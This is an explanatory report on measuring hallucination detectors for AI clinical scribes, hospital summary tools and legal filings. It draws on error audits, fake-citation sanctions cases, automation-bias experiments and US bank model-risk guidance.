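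Clinicians checked a small part of the audit. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The clinicians also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. This could mean that 31.3% is too low by a clinician's standard, or that clinicians tend to agree with any finding a reviewer shows them. The team members sell evaluation tools, though none of their products was involved. They published their prompts and findings but not the scribes' notes, so nobody else can check the figures for a particular product.

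### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, which summarises a patient's notes inside the hospital's record system. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 encounters across a seven-hospital health system. The researchers built their own detector, which split each summary into single statements and flagged those it classified as hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in 671 of the summaries, or about seven per summary.

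Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but 11.79% is the share the detector flagged, which includes its false alarms and leaves out its misses. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries and validated it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on all but nine of 295 statements (96.95%). If it disagreed with physicians equally often on the other 671 summaries, the true rate would be 8.7% if every disagreement was a false alarm and 14.8% if every one was a miss. Allowing for chance in so small a sample widens the range to roughly 6% to 17%, and the real uncertainty is greater because statements from the same summary aren't independent.

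As with VeriFact, the agreement looks high partly because most statements were correct. Because 11.79% of statements contained errors, a program that flagged nothing would have matched the physicians' judgments about 88% of the time.

Yesil Science doesn't break its figure down by severity, so it doesn't show how often dangerous errors occur. The figure also can't be compared directly with the scribe audit's 31.3%, which is a share of notes rather than statements.

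Omissions may be the larger problem with this tool. It used an average of 5.8% of a patient's available notes, so a summary could match those notes and still leave out something important. Its summaries also varied when regenerated, and only 37.9% of the 385 pairs compared had the same meaning. A doctor who checks a summary and then regenerates it would usually have to check it again.

Nearly all of the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Their caution seems reasonable. As with the scribes, it is unclear whether the product had already screened out some errors before the rest were counted. The researchers used their detector only to count errors, so the study did not compare summaries with and without a detection layer.

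### Public auditors and other health systems

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers 20 AI scribes that the province approved for doctors to buy. Its figures come from tests during procurement, not from live use. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

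These are shares of products, not of notes. If each product had a 26% chance of inventing something in any one note, about 45% of them would do so at least once in two notes, which is the share the evaluators found. The result is therefore close to those of other audits, although two recordings are far too few to estimate any single product's rate.

The evaluators' findings had little effect on which products won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points and had no minimum, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still reach the 371 points needed to pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. They also produced their notes offline, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario warned that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes, so real performance may be worse.

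Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing, according to CP24 (2026). But the scribes didn't require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and to look into requiring this confirmation, but it refused to give accuracy more weight.

Published error rates from live use are scarcer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues report that accidental omissions were the most common concern, in 18% of notes. Physicians who assess their own notes know what the patient said, but they may overlook an omission they already missed once.

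*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a much lower figure for a primary care system in Africa. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate information in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In one response, the system flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A groundedness check would have trouble catching this error, because the reading was in the patient's notes and the system misinterpreted it.

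epocrates describes a pilot of AI-drafted hospital summaries in which missing information (25%) and factual mistakes (20%) were far more common than made-up content (2%). Many of the missing items were events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, or results stored outside the notes. A detector that used the same notes as its source text couldn't have found them.

An AI tool's error rate is also easier to interpret next to the error rate for human writing. In an NYU Langone Health trial on 100 admissions, residents edited both AI-generated and physician-written summaries. The attending physicians who reviewed the edited summaries flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

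*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan that sometimes invented an average body temperature when it organised patients' vital signs. The developers instructed the model not to add new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and now display the recorded values directly. Displaying values directly is simpler and safer than adding a detector when a hospital already holds the data in structured form.

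### State Farm's filings

In a Los Angeles property dispute, a lawyer relied on a check that didn't exist. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga sued State Farm, a contractor and others in July 2024 over repairs to a house that had burned in 2020. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that a storm damaged the house during the repairs and that the work stopped before it was finished. Meni-Siliga blames State Farm's delays in approving the work. The family has since lost the house to foreclosure.

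Meni-Siliga's lawyer, Eric Khodadian, found that State Farm's motions relied on cases, quotations and holdings that didn't exist, and raised this at a court conference on August 7, 2026. State Farm's law firm, Musick, Peeler & Garrett, admitted the errors within a week (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations*). Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, told the court that he hadn't known about the AI use but accepted full responsibility.

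Katel's colleague Jacquelene Robinson had used an AI tool called Irys to generate text for eight filings. Robinson confirmed that the filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, along with some wrong case titles and quotations that weren't in the cases cited. Robinson had thought Irys was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check", but later acknowledged to the court that this was wrong.

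On this account no cite check ran, so the seven citations are not evidence that a checker missed anything. A simple database lookup would probably have found none of the seven cases and prompted someone to investigate, but Robinson believed a check had already taken place and so saw no reason to do one. A firm can prevent this fairly easily if its software shows which checks ran on a document and which citations they covered.

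CalMatters reports that the firm has updated its AI policy, though Katel gave the court no specifics. State Farm said it expects outside lawyers to confirm the accuracy of every filing. Its spokesman did not answer when asked whether it requests law firms' AI policies before hiring them.

### Other checks that failed or never happened

A similar assumption appears in the *Cassata* litigation, a malpractice claim against an architectural firm over an alleged house collapse. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that a junior lawyer apparently used AI to research and write an argument without checking that it was valid. The supervising lawyer believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw.

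Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers in the published version of the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, so subscribing to one does not make a legal argument safe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites those figures and gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeal, as a court example.

Tools that law firms build for themselves can also generate fake cases. Morgan & Morgan's in-house AI platform generated eight that its lawyers then cited in a federal court in Wyoming, according to AEI, a US think tank. The judge sanctioned Michael Morgan, one of the lawyers, in 2025. When Morgan later asked to appear in another court, the judge there cited the Wyoming case and wrote that Morgan had made "no showing" of having learned from it.

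In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned those cases, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT and submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had written those too. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they defended the false cases instead of correcting them promptly.

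A correction can also pass a check without fixing the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing didn't exist, removed the quotation marks, and left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The cases were real, so a citation lookup would have passed the filing before and after the correction. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

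More often, lawyers had a reliable check available and didn't use it. In a dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs filed over five months contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The court found that the lawyers had not checked the citations with a conventional citator, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

Courts have responded with very different penalties. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal aid provider and another to share the firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, after they filed at least eight invented citations (Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026)). In Maine, a judge imposed no fine but required a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set clear procedures to prevent a repeat (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary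 Sanctions by Judge* (2026)). In an Alabama case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court ordered payment of more than $55,000 in the other side's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

### Why 2,184 cases don't give a miss rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, created the best-known list of court cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes the list. According to Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, the database contained 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, when Charlotin updated it on October 10, 2026. Hicks writes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

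The list had 1,455 cases on May 17, and Charlotin added about five a day over the next five months. Some of that growth may come from older decisions that people reported late. The rest could come from more errors, more use of AI, or judges and opponents who now check citations more often. The total alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The count also depends on the rules for inclusion. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The State Farm filings would therefore qualify only once the court addressed them in a decision. A British list by the barrister Matthew Lee includes both suspected and confirmed cases and reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Both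 lists count cases, not errors, and one case can involve a single false citation or dozens.

Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate a detector's miss rate because it doesn't record how many hallucinations the detector screened or how many it let through. Its columns cover the AI tool, the kind of false material and the penalty, but not whether anyone ran a detector. If a detector catches an invented case before filing, the lawyer deletes it and the court never learns of it.

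Even a complete list of incidents from one checker's customers wouldn't be enough. Suppose N hallucinations go through the checker, it misses a share m of them, and a share d of those misses later appears in a court decision. The expected number of public incidents is:

N × m × d

Very different checkers can then produce the same record:

| Hallucinations screened (N) | Miss rate (m) | Misses that become public (d) | Public incidents |
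|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |

A vendor can't determine from its logs alone how many hallucinations its customers' drafts contained, because its checker may have missed some. Nobody knows what share of errors is discovered, and that share probably varies by type of error. An opponent can discover an invented case in a minute but may never notice that a brief has overstated a real one. A tool may appear often in the database simply because many people use it.

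A vendor that advertises no known incidents is relying on weak evidence. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on an error rate when no errors have been observed, doesn't apply here because it assumes that someone would have noticed every miss.

The database is more useful as a source of test material, and Charlotin has used it to develop a reference checker called PelAIkan. Running a checker on the original filings would measure how many of the known errors it catches. But judges and opponents had already found these errors, so they are probably easier to catch than average. A test on these filings alone would also give little idea of how many flags a lawyer would see on an ordinary brief.

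### An audit that could measure a layer's effect

To find out what a detection layer changes, an auditor needs the same outputs with and without it. Comparing a hospital that has a layer with one that doesn't would mix the effect of the layer with differences in patients, scribes and note formats. A better audit would work like this:

1. Save each draft as it was before the layer processed it, along with the version the layer passed on and any flags it raised.
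2. Define an error, the severity grades and the treatment of omissions before anyone sees the results.
3. Give reviewers the source text and the notes in random order, without telling them which notes the layer has changed. No reviewer should see both versions of the same note.
4. Have two people label each note independently and a third settle their disagreements.
5. Count the errors the layer removed and the ones it left, but also the correct statements it deleted and any new errors it introduced.

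If the layer only adds flags, reviewers can label a single version of each note with the flags hidden, and the auditor can then compare the labels with the flags. Reviewing only the flagged notes would take less work, but it would never find the errors that the layer missed.

Human labels can miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. An auditor could use AI to flag possible errors in both versions and have clinicians judge each one. Unlike TORTUS's checks, this AI should be separate from the layer being tested.

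The auditor should also report the results under both a strict and a lenient standard. In Fox and colleagues' study, the share of suspected errors that were confirmed differed between the best and worst scribes by a factor of about 4.5 under strict instructions and 1.2 under lenient ones. The choice of standard can therefore change a comparison even when reviewers apply it equally to every product.

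The number of notes needed depends mainly on the share of drafts that contain an error. At a 3% error rate, about 30 of 1,000 drafts would contain one. If the layer fixed 27 of them, its measured catch rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 97%. At the 31.3% error rate in the scribe audit, about 313 of 1,000 drafts would contain an error, and the range around the same measured catch rate would narrow to between 86% and 93%. Labelling took 92 minutes per note in the Mendel study. At that pace, two reviewers would need more than 3,000 hours between them to each label 1,000 notes once, and twice as long to label both versions.

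AI can reduce the cost of reviewing notes. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to review all 565 notes. But they warn that around 115 notes are too few to distinguish two products whose error rates are 10 percentage points apart. They also cite a British hospital trust's evaluation in which accuracy depended more on the clinical workflow than on the product. A hospital would therefore need enough notes from each department, not just a large total.

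Collecting matched documents from live care is practical. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, researchers at a Dutch hospital paired an AI summary with the physician's own summary for 292 patients discharged in one week. The vendor had no part in choosing the cases or analysing the results. The researchers excluded six cases in which the AI failed to produce a summary. An audit of a detection layer should keep such cases, because blocking a correct note is also a failure of the layer.

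A law firm could run the same audit on its briefs before filing them. It would save each draft, run the checker without showing anyone the results, and have experienced lawyers read every cited case. The firm would then have a record of the errors the checker caught and the ones it missed.

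## Experiments on how people check AI output that has been screened

After a detection layer has checked a clinical note or legal brief, a clinician or lawyer still has to sign it, so the number of errors that remain depends on the reader as well as the software. The layer could make readers more careful by reminding them that the draft may be wrong, or it could direct them to the lines that need checking. It could also lead them to skim everything it didn't flag.

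No published experiment appears to have tested a commercial detection layer with working clinicians, lawyers or bankers. The closest study tested a research system with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper. The rest of the evidence comes from doctors who reviewed AI output without a detection layer, and from students and members of the public who saw highlights, scores or links.

### Why an unflagged line can look approved

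Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies the idea to AI programs that audit code, it can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. With a detection layer, a doctor might delete a correct dose because of a false alarm, or sign off on a wrong one because the layer passed it.

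In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey traced this behaviour to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Giving flagged text more attention is sensible, because in the earlier example of 10,000 hospital notes, 36% of flagged notes contain an error, compared with about 0.3% of the notes that pass. The danger is that readers stop checking the text that wasn't flagged.

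Radiologists have for years used similar software, called computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a scan for them to assess. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts from such software made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without it.

A related problem on social media is the implied truth effect. When some posts carry a misinformation label, people trust the unlabelled ones more because they assume those posts passed a fact check (*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025)). The same could happen within a single document. In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a test of a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, one participant worried that readers would assume the unhighlighted text was fine.

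A confidence score can also give the impression that output has already been checked. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about such scores. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". State Farm's lawyer similarly assumed that a citation check had run when it had not.

### Doctors reviewing AI output

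In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts that no detector has screened. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained deliberate errors (PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). They then checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error adequately, epocrates reports, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%.

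This result is worrying for anyone who relies on the signature as a safeguard. It doesn't measure automation bias directly, though, because the study had no comparison group of physicians writing replies without AI, who might also have made mistakes.

A trial in Pakistan did have a comparison group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians with error-free advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with planted errors,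 scores on those three were about 28 points lower.

Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI output but does not remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's rating was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An older meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller average effect across medical decision software, where wrong advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

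Professionals may resist automation bias better than these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that did find the bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the answer. Still, Biro's physicians were experts doing a familiar job, and most of them let each error through.

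How much people edit AI drafts gives some indication of how carefully they check them in ordinary work. In the NYU Langone pilot described earlier, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-drafted summaries than of the physician-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review, even though the AI drafts needed more work and ended up with more inaccuracies.

### Highlights, scores and source links

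Marks on a text can make people check it faster but less well. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them, much as some commercial products link statements to their sources. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, from a pool in which half the answers were wrong.

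| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made students more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. *HoT* points out that this can still improve overall accuracy, because models are usually right. By these figures, accuracy would improve whenever fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong.

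But overall accuracy is the wrong target for a hospital, because it can improve while more errors get through. If the students' rates held for 10,000 answers of which 300 were wrong, highlights would save time and reduce false alarms, cutting misjudged answers from about 2,140 to 1,640. The number of wrong answers accepted, though, would rise from 83 to 136.

Highlighting the doubtful words instead of the supported ones doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty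 was highest.

| | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers (52% to 57%) as for right ones (83% to 89%). Some said the shading guided their attention. People who saw the reasoning diagram clicked fewer links and searched the web less. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

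One reason may be that the scores weren't very good. They came from the model that wrote the answers, and such models are often overconfident. The shading measured how predictable each word was, which doesn't show whether the claim is true. A detector that compares the text with a source might give readers more useful marks, and could also give them a stronger reason to trust the unmarked text.

Confidence labels can affect how accurate people think an answer is as much as whether the answer is correct. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the blood pressure drug labetalol. One wrong answer gave the usual starting dose as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average and those shown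 low confidence rated it at 3.62, and high confidence raised ratings for both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

These differences are small, and participants only rated a screenshot, without a task that required checking it. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 AI users, and only 14 said they always verify answers. Interviewees valued source links but said they might not open them when in a hurry. They preferred short excerpts from the source beside the claim, so that they wouldn't have to search a whole page.

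Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contained an inconsistency. The study suggests that software could find and highlight such inconsistencies. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases, benefited most when the AI set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A flag that shows the transcript line beside the disputed dose, rather than only the word "ungrounded", would meet that condition.

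Making people more cautious about AI advice doesn't always improve their judgement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to an AI's advice with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The changes were adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain text and leaving the answer unstated. They reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve people's ability to tell when they should follow the AI. Some participants also became more confident after making the wrong choice.

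### Three clinicians and a research detector

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a detection layer on medical summaries and watched clinicians use it. The software marks summary sentences that the source may not support in red, and important source sentences that the summary may have left out in blue. It sets its red-flag threshold with a method called conformal risk control, which uses labelled documents to limit how often a document contains an unflagged hallucination. If k of n labelled documents would contain one at a given threshold, the method requires:

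(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the chosen limit, which Bedi and colleagues set at 15%. With 350 labelled documents, k can be at most 51, and the software picks the threshold that meets this limit with the fewest flags. The guarantee holds on average for new documents like the labelled ones. It covers only what the software flags, not what a clinician then does.

In the second part, three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays. The researchers randomly chose which summaries came with flags, giving 37 reviews with flags and 38 without. The clinicians highlighted important facts missing from each summary, then edited it. GPT-5 had labeled what was missing or hallucinated.

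| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Missing facts the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Hallucinated sentences the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's main result, a rise from 50.4% to 79.0% in the share of missing facts covered, counts a fact as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by about 10 percentage points, which could be chance in a study this small. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, and by its labels editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The software brought more missing facts to the clinicians' attention, but there is no sign that more of them reached the final summary.

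The result for hallucinations is also ambiguous. Clinicians corrected more of them when they had flags, but in those reviews they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. If the flags had helped them find hallucinations, they should have edited a larger share of the flagged sentences than of the unflagged ones. However, the flags clearly didn't lead them to neglect the unflagged sentences. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, so flags could have had little effect on that clinician's edits, good or bad.

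Bedi and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it used an earlier version of the software than the rest of the paper. It came closer to hospital conditions than any other experiment here, but three co-authors reviewing test documents may behave differently from a tired doctor at the end of a clinic. The physician studies involve more realistic readers, but they can't show how a layer changes reading because none of them had one. The experiments on highlights can show that marks change behaviour, though mostly in people with no professional duty to get the answer right. None of them tested lawyers or bankers. Together, the studies make a drop in vigilance plausible, but they don't give a figure that a hospital could use for its own staff.

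### False alarms and rare errors

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false alarms that they stop responding to the real ones. *Trusting the Tool* notes that human factors researchers have long known that false alarms lead people to disregard automated aids. No experiment appears to have tracked this effect with hallucination flags over weeks of ordinary work, so the evidence is indirect.

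In one of Bedi and colleagues' examples, their software flagged six of the 33 sentences in the summary of a heart failure patient's visit. Two were unsupported, including a line about a nurse explaining the patient's medicines. The other four were false alarms, including one on a correct prescription for carvedilol, 25 mg twice daily. Checking only the flagged sentences saves time, but a clinician who dismisses four flags out of six on every note may soon dismiss them all. The proportion of false alarms was nearly the same in the earlier hospital example.

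A good layer creates a different problem by making errors rare in the text it passes. In the hospital example, a clinician who signs 20 notes a day would see about three notes with errors in a five-day week without a layer. With the layer, one in 308 passed notes has an error, so the same clinician would see one about every three weeks. Errors were far more common in the experiments, from 22% of the drafts in Biro's study to half of the answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Participants could probably tell that errors were common, but they still missed many of them.

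In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, so a detection layer that removes most errors from view could make readers trust the drafts more. But the experiment measured how often people used the tool, not how carefully they checked its work.

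In one pilot of an AI scribe, reported in Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of notes had no serious error, and clinicians signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits. Some of those notes may have needed no edits, so this doesn't prove that nobody read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Likewise, fewer clinicians will check a dose if they have to open a separate window and search the transcript.

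### The combined error rate of detector and reader

In the hospital example, 300 of the 10,000 notes contain an error, and the detector flags 270 of them and misses 30. Suppose clinicians working without a layer catch half of all errors, which is better than Biro's physicians did. Suppose also that they fix every error the layer flags. The table shows the results if they check the notes that pass just as carefully, and if they come to trust the layer and catch only a fifth of the errors in those notes.

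| | Errors without a flag | Caught by the clinician | Errors left | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, clinicians catch half | 300 | 150 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Layer, clinicians catch half | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Layer, clinicians catch a fifth | 30 | 6 | 24 | 0.24% |
| Layer, clinicians catch none | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.3% |

Clinicians who trust the layer miss nine more errors, but the hospital is still far better off than without it. Even if they never read a passed note, 30 errors would remain instead of 150. When the layer catches 90% of errors and every flagged error is fixed, less careful reading alone can't cancel the benefit.

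Neither condition is safe to assume. Let N be the number of errors, c the detector's catch rate, r the share of unflagged errors that clinicians catch and f the share of flagged errors that they fix. The number of errors left is:

N × [(1 − c)(1 − r) + c(1 − f)]

If clinicians fix every flagged error but catch only a fifth of the unflagged ones, a layer that flags a share c of the errors leaves (1 − c) × 0.8 of them uncorrected. Careful clinicians working without the layer would leave 0.5, so the layer breaks even at a catch rate of 37.5%, and below that rate more errors remain than without it. Most of the detectors described earlier exceed this rate for hallucinations. For omissions, the redesigned LLM judge in the companion study to the scribe audit caught 36.9% of affected notes, just under the break-even rate.

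The share of flagged errors that clinicians fix has a break-even point too. If the layer catches 90% of errors and clinicians catch a fifth of the rest, they have to fix at least 144 of the 270 flagged errors, or about 53%. If false alarms lead them to dismiss flags and they fix fewer than that, the hospital would do better without the layer. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study edited 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences, which shows that flagging an error doesn't guarantee its correction. The study isn't an example of a layer doing harm, however, because the same clinicians were at least as thorough with unflagged sentences.

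More errors can get through if the layer ignores a whole class of them. In the study of mock consultations by TORTUS staff, doctors found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. Clinicians who caught half of each would leave 185 errors. If a layer caught 90% of the hallucinations but didn't check for omissions, and clinicians who trusted it caught only a fifth of the errors it didn't flag, about seven hallucinations and 229 omissions would remain, or 236 major errors in total. Clinicians would have to catch about 37% of the unflagged errors to leave no more than they would without the layer. A hospital could reduce this risk by telling clinicians what the layer checks and having them look for missing facts before they see any flags. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it.

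A hospital could measure its own clinicians' catch rate by showing flags on a random half of its notes and hiding them on the rest. To distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 20%, it would need about 40 unflagged errors in each half, and more if a few clinicians reviewed most of the notes. At one error per 308 passed notes, each half would need over 12,000 passed notes to contain that many natural errors, so the hospital would probably have to plant some. It could slip them into test records a few at a time, so that errors stay rare and clinicians don't learn to expect them.

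## What regulators and professional bodies ask for

None of the main rules and guidance for banks, hospitals and law firms appears to set a minimum catch rate or a maximum false alarm rate for hallucination detectors. Regulators mostly rely on general duties, such as validating models, supervising staff and checking work before it goes out, and each firm has to decide how those duties apply to a detector. The duties vary a lot in how much testing they call for and whether anyone can enforce them.

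### US banks before April 2026

For 15 years, US banks checked their models against SR 11-7 guidance. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance predates generative AI, but its approach suits a detector well. Validation had three core parts, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The last column applies them to a bank that buys a detector for its customer service chatbot.

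| Part of validation | Question | Applied to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Does the design suit the use? | Can a classifier trained on news articles judge replies about mortgages? |
| Outcomes analysis | Do the model's outputs match what turned out to be true? | How often do its flags agree with staff labels on the bank's own replies? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Does it still work? | Do the results hold after the vendor updates the detector or the bank changes its chatbot? |

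SR 11-7 also covered the analysis of overrides, cases in which staff overruled a model. For a detector, the bank would work out how many of the flags that staff dismissed were correct, which would directly check for alert fatigue.

According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the old guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. It stressed that validators should be independent, and suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. A bank using a vendor's model was supposed to get evidence of how the vendor had developed it, validate it independently and have a plan in case the vendor stopped supplying it. Under that guidance, a bank buying Amazon's logic-based checker would have asked for the test behind "up to 99% accuracy", then run the checker on its own policies. A bank using Cleanlab's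 detector would have needed a fallback before Handshake bought the company.

### What SR 26-2 changed

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

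For the models it does cover, SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation but drops the annual schedule and most of the detail. Orrick notes that the agencies now judge validation by the rigor of the review, not by where the reviewers sit in the organization. The guidance on vendor models is also lighter. The agencies accept that a vendor's trade secrets may limit what a bank can see. They describe sound practice as understanding the model, monitoring it and analysing its outcomes, and they no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan.

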